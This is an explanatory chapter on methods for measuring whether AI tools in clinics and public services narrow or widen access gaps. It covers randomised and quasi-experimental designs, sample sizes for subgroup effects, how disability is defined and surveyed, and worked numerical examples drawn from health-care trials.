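The vendor can truthfully say that the gap at its clinics shrank by four points after the AI arrived, but the gap would have shrunk by five without it. The target group gained ten points and would have gained seven anyway, so the AI's effect on it is three points. The comparison group gained six points and would have gained two anyway, so the effect there is four. The gap effect is 3 − 4, or −1, which means the AI left the gap one point wider than it would have been, even though both groups benefited.

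Whether the AI appears to widen the gap still depends on the formula. The failure ratio is worse with the AI (2.9) than without it (2.4), but the success ratio is about 0.70 either way.

This calculation assumes that the clinics with AI would otherwise have been like the clinics without it. How far to trust that assumption depends on why some clinics have AI and others don't. A comparison at a single date is especially weak. *AI-assisted hierarchical primary care and health equity among older adults*, a study of patients with chronic diseases in China, found that AI in a clinic was associated with better access to information and services, but the researchers acknowledge that their data can't show that the AI came before the better access.

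### Random assignment

The most reliable method is to choose at random who gets the tool. The evaluator lists everyone eligible, offers the AI to a random selection and follows up everybody. If the sample is large enough, the two sets of people will be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells evaluators to consider experiments first, since the provider of a digital tool can usually control who gets it. To estimate a gap effect, the evaluator randomises separately within the target group and the comparison group, which takes a much larger sample than estimating one average effect.

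*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) used the gap as its main outcome. The researchers asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and reply to an email from a fictional boss, and gave some of them an assistant running on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Without the assistant, people with more education outscored those with less by 0.548 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary). The assistant raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834. The gap effect was therefore about +0.41, and the gap fell to 0.139.

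The experiment placed the assistant on the task screen, so its results are little evidence of who would find or pay for such a tool in ordinary life. The direction of the effect may also differ for other tasks. Cruces and colleagues cite a trial by Otis and colleagues of AI business advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs. The average effect on revenue and profit was not significant, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost.

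### Counting everyone who was offered the tool

Outside the laboratory, many people never use the tool they are offered. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomised access to a chatbot at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in the summer of 2025. Patients who had booked online could describe their symptoms to it before seeing the doctor, but they used it before only 17% of the visits for which they had access. Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were the most likely to use it, so a comparison of users with non-users would partly reflect those differences rather than the chatbot's effect.

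Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by comparing everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. Offering the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. If the offer affected only the people who used the chatbot, the effect on users was about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.171).

The effect on users can help a patient decide whether to try the chatbot, but the gap depends on everyone, including the people who ignored the link. In the earlier example, a booking assistant raised any user's chance of a useful visit by 20 points, and 80% of younger patients used it compared with 30% of over-75s. Introducing the assistant therefore had a gap effect of −10 points, even though the gap effect among users was zero.

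Counting only the people a service reached can be misleading, as a Swiss trial shows. In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) used a machine-learning model to identify patients at the University Hospital of Zurich who were likely to miss an MRI scan. Staff phoned some of them with a reminder.

| Patients | Appointments | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, no call | 460 | 22.0% |
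| Assigned a call | 274 | 21.9% |
| – answered | 158 | 18.4% |
| – did not answer | 116 | 26.7% |

Patients who answered the calls missed fewer scans than the control group, but this seems to be because people who answer the phone are more likely to attend anyway. The control group also includes people who would have answered, but nobody knows who they are, so their rate has to be estimated. If an unanswered call has no effect, the control patients who wouldn't have answered should have missed about 26.7% of their scans. For the control group's overall rate to be 22.0%, those who would have answered must have missed about 18.5%, almost exactly the rate among patients who did answer.

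The trial was too small to rule out a true reduction of up to about six points. The control group also included patients from days when staff made no calls, so not every assignment was random.

Intention-to-treat analysis includes only people who entered the trial. Chen and colleagues randomised patients when they booked online, which excluded the third of outpatients who walked in without booking online. If those patients were the least likely to use a chatbot, its effect across all the hospital's patients would be smaller and more unequal than in the trial.

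### Spillovers and randomising whole sites

Individual randomisation assumes that giving the AI to one person doesn't change what happens to another. A clinic with a fixed number of appointments breaks that assumption. Say 1,000 patients want 500 appointments, and a random half get a booking assistant. If 60% of that half get an appointment, only 40% of the others can, and the trial shows an effect of 20 percentage points. Yet the clinic would see 500 patients whether everyone had the assistant or no one did.

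Randomising whole clinics accounts for any patients who lose out to the assistant's users, because each clinic's figures include them. The evaluator needs a fair number of clinics, and patients mustn't move between them to get the AI. With only ten clinics, chance could easily put the best-run ones in the same group, even if each clinic had thousands of patients.

Chen and colleagues randomised both doctors and patients. They first split 179 doctors into two groups: two-thirds could see patients with chatbot access, and one-third could not. They then randomised access among the first group's patients. If meeting chatbot users had changed doctors' habits, the first group would have treated their other patients differently from how the second group treated theirs. The team found no such difference. However, patients had used the chatbot before fewer than one in ten of the first group's visits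 in the trial, so heavier use might still change how doctors behave.

Some services can randomise time instead. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes a trial that randomly assigned weekdays to AI triage of chest X-rays or to routine care. This design needs only one site, but a backlog from an AI day could carry over into the next day and make the comparison less reliable.

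### Phased rollout in random order

If every clinic will eventually get the AI, managers can still randomise the order. In a stepped-wedge trial, all clinics start without the AI and switch to it on scheduled dates until every clinic has it. At each stage, the evaluator compares clinics that have switched with those still waiting.

The comparison has to be within the same period, because the time with AI falls mostly towards the end. Suppose four clinics adopt the AI one by one over a year, after a first quarter in which none has it. For unrelated reasons, the success rate for over-75s rises by two points a quarter at every clinic, from 50% in the first quarter to 58% in the fifth. Averaged over all clinics and quarters, the rate is 56% with the AI and 52% without it, so the AI would appear to have raised the rate by four points even though it had no effect. If the younger patients' rate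 didn't change, the AI would also appear to have narrowed the gap by four points. The analysis must therefore allow each group its own trend over time.

*Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge* reports a completed trial of this kind, though it did not test AI. Ten American clinics that served many disadvantaged patients switched to an online decision aid in random order between June 2019 and December 2021. The pandemic began partway through. Comparing clinics within each period removes the effect of a shock that hits them all equally, but not the effect of one that closes only some of them.

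Rollout schedules also slip. A stepped-wedge trial of AI for reading chest X-rays in Brazil formally began in October 2024, but only three of its 13 centres had finished their preparations by November 2025, according to *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*. If organisers let the most prepared sites go first, the order is no longer random, and the early adopters may simply be better run.

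### Randomised encouragement

When everyone already has access to a tool, the evaluator can randomly choose who gets a letter, a phone call or a training session about it. The difference in average outcomes between the people encouraged and the rest is the effect of the encouragement. Dividing that difference by the increase in use gives the effect of the AI on the people who used it because they were encouraged.

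| Result of a letter about the assistant | Over-75s | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the assistant | 20% → 40% | 60% → 90% |
| Increase in patients getting a visit | 4 points | 3 points |
| Effect per person persuaded | 20 points | 10 points |

In this made-up case, the letter narrows the gap by one point. The last row suggests a much larger narrowing, but only among people who changed their behaviour because of the letter. Over-75s who respond to a letter about an app may be unusually confident with phones, and the 60% who still don't use the assistant might gain little from it. The last row also excludes people who were already using it.

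The division also assumes that the letter affects visits only by getting people to use the assistant, and that it discourages nobody from using the assistant. A letter that reminds an 80-year-old that she is overdue for a check-up could lead her to ring reception and book without using the assistant, and the calculation would count that visit as an effect of the AI.

### Difference-in-differences and the triple difference

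Often nobody plans an evaluation until the AI is already running. The evaluator can then look for similar clinics that never adopted it. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at those clinics from the change at the AI clinics. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that both sets of clinics would have changed by the same amount without the AI.

A triple difference does this separately for the target and comparison groups, then subtracts one result from the other. The first table in this section is an example: (10 − 7) − (6 − 2) = −1.

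*Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (2025) points out that this method doesn't need parallel trends within each group. If the AI clinics were better managed and would have gained an extra two points for everyone even without the AI, both groups' estimates would be two points too high, and subtracting one from the other would remove the error. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) notes that the bias has to be the same in both comparisons. An AI clinic that hired an interpreter in the month it introduced the AI would break this condition, because the interpreter helps only one group.

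*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compares Johns Hopkins Medicine primary care clinics with and without an AI system that examines images of the retina and diagnoses diabetic eye disease on the spot. Some clinics had the system from 2020, while patients at the others still needed a referral to an eye specialist. From 2019 to 2021, the share of diabetic patients who had their yearly eye exam rose 7.6 percentage points more at the AI clinics than at the others, after adjustment for differences between patients.

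The table shows triple differences, in percentage points, calculated from the changes that Huang and colleagues report for each group. The ranges are rough because they come from combining the published confidence intervals as if the changes were independent.

| Target group and comparison group | Target group's change: AI clinics, other clinics | Comparison group's change: AI clinics, other clinics | Gap effect (rough range) |
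|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid and commercial insurance | +13.7, −4.9 | +9.6, +1.9 | +10.9 (1 to 20) |
| Black and White patients | +12.2, −0.6 | +5.8, +0.3 | +7.3 (3 to 12) |
| Non-English and English speakers | +2.8, +0.7 | +8.9, +0.3 | −6.5 (−20 to +7) |

At the AI clinics, patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) were 13 points behind commercially insured patients in 2019 and 9 points behind in 2021. At the other clinics, they went from slightly ahead to 5 points behind. The AI therefore looks better when its clinics are compared with the others than when they are considered alone, which is the reverse of the invented example. But the number of Medicaid patients at the other clinics fell from 646 to 332, so the 2021 group may have been quite different from the 2019 group.

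At the AI clinics in 2019, 45.5% of Black patients and 45.7% of White patients had the exam, so there was hardly a gap to close. By 2021, Black patients were ahead, at 57.4% against 51.0%. The figure for Black patients therefore doesn't show a narrowed gap, though their higher rate may be welcome because Black patients with type 2 diabetes are more likely to develop the disease.

Non-English speakers also started level with English speakers at the AI clinics and ended seven points behind. Only 130 non-English speakers attended those clinics in 2021, and chance could explain the whole difference. A hospital with this result would still have good reason to check which languages its staff and instructions cover.

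The AI clinics served poorer areas, and 2021 was a year of recovery from the pandemic. If poorer and richer patients recovered at different speeds in different neighbourhoods, the triple-difference estimate would wrongly include some of that difference in the AI's effect. Spillovers could also bias the estimate. For instance, AI exams might free up specialists' appointments, which would help patients at the clinics without AI and make the AI look less useful. *Three's a crowd* (2026) proposes adding a control group that the intervention can't affect, to estimate the spillover separately.

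### Cut-offs

A benefits agency might offer AI help to every claimant whose vulnerability score is at least 60. Claimants who score 59 and 61 are probably much alike, so a jump in completed claims at 60 suggests that the help worked. This method, called regression discontinuity, requires that nothing else changes at the cut-off and that nobody can manipulate a score to reach it. Comparing the jump for disabled claimants with the jump for nondisabled claimants estimates how the help changed the gap between them.

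That gap effect applies only to people near the cut-off. *The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) found that students who narrowly failed a first course were less likely to drop out than those who narrowly passed, but this may not be true of students who failed badly. Similarly, help that works for claimants who score 61 may be useless to those who score 95. If the rule also defines the target group, for example by offering the tool only to people over 75, nobody in the comparison group gets the AI, so the design can't show how it would affect them.

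*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) analyses a subtler problem, which arises in hospital alerts when an AI model repeatedly updates a patient's score. Some evaluations use each patient's highest score to classify the patient as above or below the alert threshold. A patient might score just above the threshold in the morning and, without help, would have scored far above it by evening. If the alert brings a doctor and the evening score stays low, the patient's highest score remains the one just above the threshold. Very sick patients therefore accumulate just above the threshold, with no similar patients just below it, so the alert looks less effective than it is.

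In one of Hait's mathematical examples, an alert that actually cuts the risk of a bad outcome by four percentage points appears to raise it by one. Analysts usually check whether unexpectedly many people sit on one side of the score cutoff, but they would find nothing in this example because alerts lower some patients' later scores and raise others', and the numbers cancel out. Using only each patient's first score solves the problem if early and late alerts have the same effect.

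### Models that change during the study

The AI can change during an evaluation. If an update halfway through a trial changes the effect on the gap from −4 points to +4, the trial's overall estimate will be zero, which is wrong for both versions. In a stepped-wedge trial, the clinics that switch to the AI last use only the newest version, so improvements in the model are confounded with the order of the rollout.

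A model can become less accurate as conditions change, even if nobody alters it. McMahon and colleagues trained theirs on appointments from 2015 to 2021. Its most useful predictor was a missing reason for the appointment, which applied to about 13% to 15% of appointments in the early years but 5% to 6% by the time of the trial. The model's accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.61 before the trial began, on a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

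Freezing the model for the length of the study gives the clearest answer, but that answer applies to a product that may soon disappear. Researchers can instead evaluate whatever the vendor supplies, log every update and report results for each version. Either way, they should tell readers which model people used, as the UK Government's guidance recommends.

### What to compare the AI with

*Y*(0) is the outcome without the AI, but "without the AI" can mean several things. The table extends the earlier example. Patients might have no booking service and have to turn up and wait, they might use the existing phone line, or the AI's budget might pay for more receptionists instead.

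| Baseline | Target group | Comparison group | AI's effect on target group | Gap effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No booking service | 35% | 65% | +25 points | +4 points |
| Existing phone line | 57% | 82% | +3 points | −1 point |
| Same money spent on receptionists | 66% | 84% | −6 points | −8 points |

The AI clinics' rates are 60% and 86% whichever baseline is used. Compared with one baseline, the assistant helps a lot and narrows the gap. Compared with another, it helps modestly and slightly widens the gap. Compared with a third, it wastes money that could have done more for older patients.

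The right baseline depends on the decision. For a night-time helpline in a district that has never had one, the baseline may be no service. A clinic considering replacing its phone line should compare the AI with the phone line, and a health authority dividing up a budget should compare it with the best alternative. Vendors often prefer the comparison with no service, which is usually the easiest to win. In its guidance, the UK Government tells evaluators to document exactly what "business as usual" consists of before the AI is introduced, because it is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

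Trials of similar tools can use different baselines. In Zurich, the control group got no reminder. According to the Penn PAIR Center's *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments*, an American trial sent text messages to everyone and added automated calls for some. The calls cut missed appointments from 11.3% to 9.6%. A trial of AI eye exams for young people with diabetes used a harder comparison, giving the control group extra education about the exams along with the usual referral. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports that the AI still raised exam completion.

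The comparison also has to isolate the AI's effect. In the Zurich trial, the model had picked the patients in both groups, so the trial tested the phone calls, not the model. To test the model, staff could phone the patients it picked and an equal number chosen by a simple rule, such as having missed an appointment before, and compare the results. Case Western Reserve University (2023) reports a more encouraging result from Cleveland, where personal outreach to patients whom an AI model flagged as likely to miss appointments improved attendance, especially among Black patients. But the outreach might have worked as well if staff had chosen patients by a simple rule.

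Sometimes the best alternative to the AI is to do more of what the service already does. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares improving predictions of who needs help with expanding the capacity to screen people. Expanding capacity had the larger impact except when the existing predictions explained almost none or almost all of the differences in people's outcomes. Which is better value also depends on what each costs.

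A control group without AI is also getting harder to arrange, because people can use chatbots on their own. Chen and colleagues chose a largely rural hospital partly because few of its patients were likely to use one, and they cite OpenAI's figure that about 230 million people a week discuss their health with ChatGPT. In most cities, a trial now measures what an official tool adds to the tools people already use. If the people the target group is being compared with use those tools more, the official tool could narrow the gap simply by giving the target group what the others already had.

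### Whether trials are too slow for AI

Many people who build AI tools think trials take too long. In IDinsight's *Evaluating AI for social impact*, Temina Madon, co-founder of the Agency Fund, says that organisations often turn to trials before they understand how people experience their product. J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, likewise advises funders not to demand impact evaluations too early in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*. They are right about early prototypes, because a trial of a chatbot that keeps crashing can't show whether a working version would help people. The British government has moved in a similar direction. The Civil Service blog's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) describes a new annex to the official evaluation manual on testing and adapting a programme before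 assessing its full impact.

Trials can be quick. The American reminder trial covered 59,994 patients in four weeks, and the Sichuan experiment took a month. Better health or higher earnings take years to appear, but whether someone got an appointment or a payment is usually clear within weeks.

IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes that developers wait until the product is stable, run one full trial comparing people who have it with people who don't, and then test each later change by randomly giving users the old or the new version (an A/B test). They would run a new full trial when the product, its users or the alternatives have changed enough. Between full trials, they could use early measures, such as how often people use the tool, in place of outcomes that take longer to appear, if the first trial showed that these measures predict those outcomes.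 IDinsight acknowledges that adding up the gains from successive tests requires strong assumptions.

The Agency Fund's *Evidential* explains that a trial can show whether a programme works at all if it includes people who weren't offered it. An A/B test usually compares versions of a tool among people who already use it, so it can also mislead about access gaps. Suppose a new version raises success by five points among over-75s who use it and by two points among younger users, which appears to narrow the gap by three points. If 30% of the over-75s and 80% of the younger patients use it, the average gains across all patients in each group are 1.5 and 1.6 points, and the gap widens slightly. Developers can correct for this if they know what share of each group uses the tool, which the test doesn't measure.

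Some findings about an older model still apply when a newer one replaces it. In Sichuan, a third of outpatients never booked online and most of those offered the chatbot ignored it, and a more capable chatbot wouldn't by itself change either fact. For findings that do depend on the model, researchers can rerun old conversations on new models. Chen and colleagues sent their patients' opening messages to six widely used models to check whether the advice they had studied was specific to one product.

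### Whether trials are fair to people in need

The objection that a control group cruelly withholds a tool from people who are badly served assumes that the tool helps. The struggling Kenyan entrepreneurs ended up worse off with AI advice, and without a control group they might have blamed the economy. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* says that completed trials of AI programmes are still scarce, so for most tools nobody knows whether they help.

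A new service often can't reach everyone at first, so some people have to wait whatever the evaluator does. First come, first served favours people with good connections and free time, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance and also produces evidence of the service's effects. Researchers have randomised the rollout of new welfare systems in India on this basis. Stepped-wedge trials, in which every site eventually gets the tool, suit cases where refusing anyone permanently would be hard to defend. But the tool may turn out to do harm, so the organisers should agree in advance to stop if the target group does worse, even if the average improves.

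Trials also create duties towards the people who do get the AI. *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* reports that several members of an expert panel on AI eye screening worried about telling more people that they might have an eye disease without giving them a way to get treatment. A hospital that tests such a tool on uninsured patients should arrange the treatment first.

It is hard to justify giving a control group no support when there is already good evidence that the support helps. A hospital, for example, should not leave deaf patients without captions or an interpreter to test whether these help. It could instead randomly assign patients to AI captions or a human captioner, and compare how many in each group understood the doctor.

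## Measuring effects for small and varied groups

Even a well-run randomised trial may be too small to show whether an AI tool changed an access gap. Researchers usually recruit enough people to detect an average effect, but far more are needed to detect a difference in effect between two groups. The problem is worst for disabled people, who are often a small share of a service's users and whose needs vary widely.

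### Why a gap needs a larger trial

Suppose a trial has *N* participants, a share *p* of them belong to the target group, and a random half of each group gets the AI. Outcomes vary between people with standard deviation *σ*. The average effect is the difference between two averages, each based on *N*/2 people, so its variance (a measure of how much chance can move the estimate) is:

*σ*²/(*N*/2) + *σ*²/(*N*/2) = 4*σ*²/*N*

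The target group has only *pN* members, so the variance of its own effect is 4*σ*²/(*pN*). For the comparison group, the variance is 4*σ*²/((1 − *p*)*N*). The gap effect is the difference between these two effects, and the variances of independent estimates add up even when one estimate is subtracted from the other:

4*σ*²/(*pN*) + 4*σ*²/((1 − *p*)*N*) = 4*σ*²/(*p*(1 − *p*)*N*)

The variance of the gap effect is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) times that of the average effect, where *p* is the target group's share of participants. Detecting a gap effect as large as the average effect therefore requires a sample larger by the same factor. The factor is 4 when the groups are equal, about 11 when the target group is 10% of participants, and 101 when it is 1%. Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013) derive the same variance for medical trials in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor*.

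If success rates are near 50%, a trial needs about 3,140 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of five percentage points. The table shows how many it needs to detect a gap effect.

| Target group's share | Gap effect of 5 points | Gap effect of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12,600 | 50,200 |
| 10% | 34,900 | 139,500 |
| 5% | 66,100 | 264,400 |

The last column matters because the difference in effect between groups is often smaller than the average effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, uses half the average effect as a reasonable default for that difference. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect then has only a 10% chance of detecting the difference, even if the groups are the same size. If the target group is 10% of the sample, the chance is about 7%, and roughly one in eight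 statistically significant results would point in the wrong direction.

That default doesn't suit a tool that removes a barrier only the target group faces. If that group is 10% of participants and only they gain, the effect on the gap is ten times the average effect and takes about a ninth of the sample to detect.

The derivation assumes that one person's outcome doesn't affect another's, that researchers learn everyone's outcome, and that outcomes vary equally in both groups, with and without the AI. The last assumption is often unrealistic for yes-or-no outcomes, which vary most when the success rate is near 50%. If the target group makes up 10% of participants and succeeds 50% of the time, while the comparison group succeeds 90% of the time, the factor is more than 20 instead of 11. Trials that randomise whole clinics need different formulas, such as those in *Sample Size Requirements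 to Test Subgroup-Specific Treatment Effects in Cluster-Randomized Trials*.

The right way to check whether a tool helps one group more than another is to test the gap effect itself. Some researchers instead test each group separately and conclude that the tool works for one and not the other. *p value variability and subgroup testing* shows why this is a mistake. If a tool helps two groups of equal size by the same amount, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect, there is a 50% chance that the result will be significant in exactly one group. If the target group makes up 10% of the sample, there is about a 65% chance that the comparison group's gain will be significant and the target group's won't. In four reviews that Reichmann and colleagues cite, the share of medical trials reporting a formal test for a difference in effect between groups ranged from 6% to 43%.

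### Who counts as disabled

The target group's size and its measured gap both depend on how researchers record disability. Many national surveys use six questions designed by the Washington Group, a United Nations body on disability statistics. The questions cover difficulty seeing, hearing, walking or climbing steps, remembering or concentrating, washing or dressing, and communicating. Under the usual rule, a person counts as disabled if they answer "a lot of difficulty" or "cannot do at all" to at least one question. The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey has six similar yes-or-no questions, with one about running errands instead of communicating.

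Other researchers ask whether people consider themselves disabled. Rennane and Morris (2025), in *A comparative analysis of self-identification and functional measures of disability*, compared this method with the Washington Group and census questions in an American online panel. The Washington Group questions identified about 10% of adults, self-identification about 18% and the census questions nearly 20%. Only 6.6% both identified as disabled and met the Washington Group's definition, and they had the worst health and lowest incomes. Of those who identified as disabled but didn't meet the Washington Group's definition, 32% were working, compared with 62% of those who met the definition but didn't identify as disabled. An evaluator of an AI job-search tool would therefore measure a very different initial employment gap depending on which question they used.

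The Washington Group questions are particularly likely to leave out people with mental illness. *Comparing Measures Of Functional Difficulty With Self-Identified Disability* (Hall, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 2,164 American adults who had reported a disability or a condition that affected their daily lives. The Washington Group questions missed 43% of them, including 59% of those whose main disability was a mental illness. The census questions missed 20% of all participants. Many participants came through disability organisations, so these rates may not hold for the whole population.

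Changing a survey's questions can make it look as if the population has changed. *2022 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report* (Steinweg, Young and colleagues, 2023) describes a Census Bureau field test that randomly divided addresses between two sets of disability questions. Under the existing questions, 13.9% of people counted as disabled, compared with 8.1% under a version of the Washington Group's questions. The bureau dropped its plan to switch to the new questions for 2025 after public objections, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

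The definition of disability can change the measured gap. Suppose 80 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have severe difficulties, and 50% of them get the visits they need. Another 120 have moderate difficulties, and 70% of them get their visits, as do 80% of the other 800 patients. The gap is about 29 points if only severe difficulties count as disability, and 18 if moderate ones count too. If the clinic changed its form to count moderate difficulties in the month it launched an AI assistant, it could report an 11-point improvement without anyone getting an extra visit.

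Benefit records are cheap to use and show who has official status, but they omit people who never applied or whose claims failed, so they are a poor way to define the target group for a tool that helps people claim benefits. Official status also overlaps only partly with survey answers. In Japan, disability certificates entitle holders to services and financial support. *Characteristics of the Washington Group Short Set in Assessing Functional Difficulty* (Saito and Imahashi, 2025) found that 54% of people with certificates for milder leg impairments, and 29% of those with severe ones, did not count as disabled under the Washington Group's rule.

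An assistive tool can move people out of the target group. The Washington Group asks about difficulty hearing "even if using a hearing aid", so a good hearing aid can change a person's answer from "a lot of difficulty" to "some". AI captions might similarly change someone's answer about communicating. The evaluator should therefore settle who is in the group before the launch, as with the clinic patients who bought smartphones.

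### The privacy cost of asking

People have good reasons not to answer questions about disability. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) cites a field study in which job applicants who disclosed a disability got 26% fewer positive responses from employers, even though the disability was unlikely to affect their work.

Removing names from a dataset may not protect people in small groups. A common safeguard, k-anonymity, requires each person in a dataset to share their recorded characteristics with at least *k* − 1 others. *AI and Accessibility* (2019) warns that this may fail for small disability populations. For example, a town may have only one deafblind woman in her thirties. Data can also harm people who aren't in it. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025) describes a scenario in which a government releases records without names that list people's age, sex, race, type of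 work and whether they have a cognitive disability. Someone then uses the records to train a model that guesses which job applicants have such a disability.

If people don't disclose their disabilities, the evaluator will count some of them as nondisabled, which usually makes the gap look smaller. Asking about a practical need, such as whether someone uses a screen reader, can reveal less personal information than asking for a diagnosis and is often more useful. The evaluator can also keep the answers from staff who make decisions about the people surveyed, and avoid publishing figures for very small groups, though someone should still examine those figures.

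Some people can't answer surveys because the surveys aren't accessible to them. In *Disability data futures* (2024), Bonnielin Swenor cites a review of American federal surveys, none of which had procedures to make data collection accessible to disabled people.

### What pooling hides

Researchers often combine all disabled people to get a large enough sample. This can hide opposite effects, as with robotaxis, which may help blind riders while excluding people who can't leave their wheelchairs. Suppose a clinic replaces its online booking form with a voice assistant, which raises blind patients' chance of getting a visit by ten percentage points and lowers deaf patients' chance by ten. If 60% of the target group is blind and 40% is deaf, the group's average gain is two points. If nondisabled patients also gain two points, the gap effect is zero. Even a trial with a million patients would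 miss the harm to deaf patients by comparing only these averages.

Looking at disability separately from income, age or language causes a similar problem. The table shows an invented clinic with 10,000 patients.

| Patients | Number | AI's effect on the chance of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Nondisabled, fluent in English | 8,100 | +6 points |
| Nondisabled, limited English | 900 | +6 points |
| Disabled, fluent in English | 900 | +8 points |
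| Disabled, limited English | 100 | −12 points |

Disabled and nondisabled patients both gain six points on average, so an analysis by disability shows no change in the gap. In an analysis by language, people with limited English gain 4.2 points and fluent speakers gain 6.2, which looks like a mild disadvantage. Neither analysis shows that 100 people are much worse off.

Groups defined by several characteristics are often very small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of 5,000 diabetes patients. It includes 620 women over 80, only six of whom were Hispanic. Researchers often drop such groups or merge them into "other".

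When a group is too small, no difference in how a system treats it can reach statistical significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the minimum numbers needed for AI systems that approve or refuse people. If a system refuses 30% of everyone, it has to refuse at least six members of a group of ten before the difference is significant. If it refuses 90% of everyone, a group needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant, even if the system refuses all of them. For smaller groups, a result of "no significant difference" is not evidence either way about whether the system treats them fairly.

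Evaluators also have to decide whether to adjust for income. In Rennane and Morris's survey, nearly nine in ten of the people who both identified as disabled and reported functional difficulties had below-median household incomes. Comparing them with nondisabled people on the same income helps isolate barriers other than money. But disability can reduce a person's income, so the adjustment also removes part of the disadvantage that an evaluator may want to measure. Reporting the gap with and without the adjustment shows both the overall disadvantage and how much of it remains between people on the same income.

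### Getting more from small groups

The most direct remedy is oversampling, which means recruiting extra members of the target group. If disabled people make up 10% of a service's users, making them half of a trial's participants reduces the number of people needed to detect the five-point gap effect in the earlier table from 34,900 to 12,600. The evaluator must then weight the groups by their real shares when calculating the overall average. Setting quotas also protects against recruiting too few people from the target group. If planners expect a 10% share and only 5% turn up, the chance of detecting the gap effect falls from a planned 80% to about 53%. Reichmann and colleagues note that quotas can delay a trial, because staff turn away people from a group that is already full, and can make the participants less typical.

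Several clinics can combine their data when none has enough patients alone. They need to ask about disability in the same way, which is far from standard practice. *Understanding disability from a secondary data lens perspective* found 137 disability-related questions in 32 British surveys. The clinics also need to share individual records where privacy rules allow, so analysts can compare groups within each clinic. Comparing published averages from different studies is much weaker. *The lack of statistical power of subgroup analyses in meta-analyses* calculated that detecting a small difference between two sets of studies can take 498 studies, 83 times as many as the main analysis needs.

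Hierarchical models improve estimates for small groups by borrowing information from related ones. In a simple version, the model takes a weighted average:

Estimate = *w* × group's own result + (1 − *w*) × average of related groups

*w* = variance of true effects between groups ÷ (that variance + variance of the group's own result)

Suppose the 100 disabled patients with limited English have a measured effect of −12 points with a standard error of 10, related groups average +6, and true effects vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5. Then *w* is 25 ÷ (25 + 100), or 0.2, and the estimate is +2.4 points, so an apparent harm becomes an estimated benefit. That adjustment is sensible if the −12 was mostly chance, but badly wrong if the assistant really fails these patients. With a standard error of 2.5, *w* would be 0.8 and the estimate −8.4.

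Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible regression to estimate how well a model works for small groups. For Hispanic women over 80, it can draw on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. In tests on two public datasets and on partly artificial data, it was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's result separately. A method that is more accurate across many groups may still not improve the estimate for the most unusual one, so the evaluator should publish the unadjusted results too.

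Researchers can also measure the same person many times. A blind office worker could do a series of similar tasks and be randomly assigned to use or not use an AI agent for each one. This removes differences between people from the comparison. In Kodandaram and colleagues' diary study, eight blind people gave an agent an average of 157 commands each. If the researchers had randomly withheld the agent for half of each person's commands, they could have estimated its effect on that person's success rate with a standard error of about eight points, which would be enough to detect large effects but not small ones. The method suits frequent tasks better than a yearly benefit claim, and practice on one task can affect performance on the next. It also provides little evidence about people outside the study, however many times each participant repeats a task.

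Interviews can reveal a problem without measuring how common it is. If a barrier affects 20% of a group and researchers interview ten randomly chosen members, there is an 89% chance that at least one has encountered it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). For a barrier that affects 5%, the chance is 40%. If one deaf patient explains that a clinic's voice assistant hangs up on relay calls, the clinic has enough reason to check and probably enough detail to reproduce the fault.

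### When a gap justifies action

Evaluators studying small groups often have to decide what to do before they have a clear answer. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding whether to fix a gap in how well an AI model works for different groups, collect more data, monitor the gap or do nothing. The rule is based on the size of the observed gap, the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. The amount of evidence required depends on the stakes and the cost of acting.

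In simulations, acting whenever the observed gap looked large produced false alarms in 37% of cases that needed no action and missed 16% of real problems. The proposed rule cut these rates to 4% and 5%. The average cost of the decisions fell by only 19%, presumably because waiting for more data adds to it. Fan and Wang also applied the rule to 38 audits of standard datasets. An organisation going by the size of the gap alone would have tried to fix it in 32 of them. The proposed rule recommended fixing it in eight and collecting more data in 20 of the others. The right decisions for these audits are unknown, so the results don't show whether the rule improves decisions. Fan and Wang did not test it on a live service or on data about disability.

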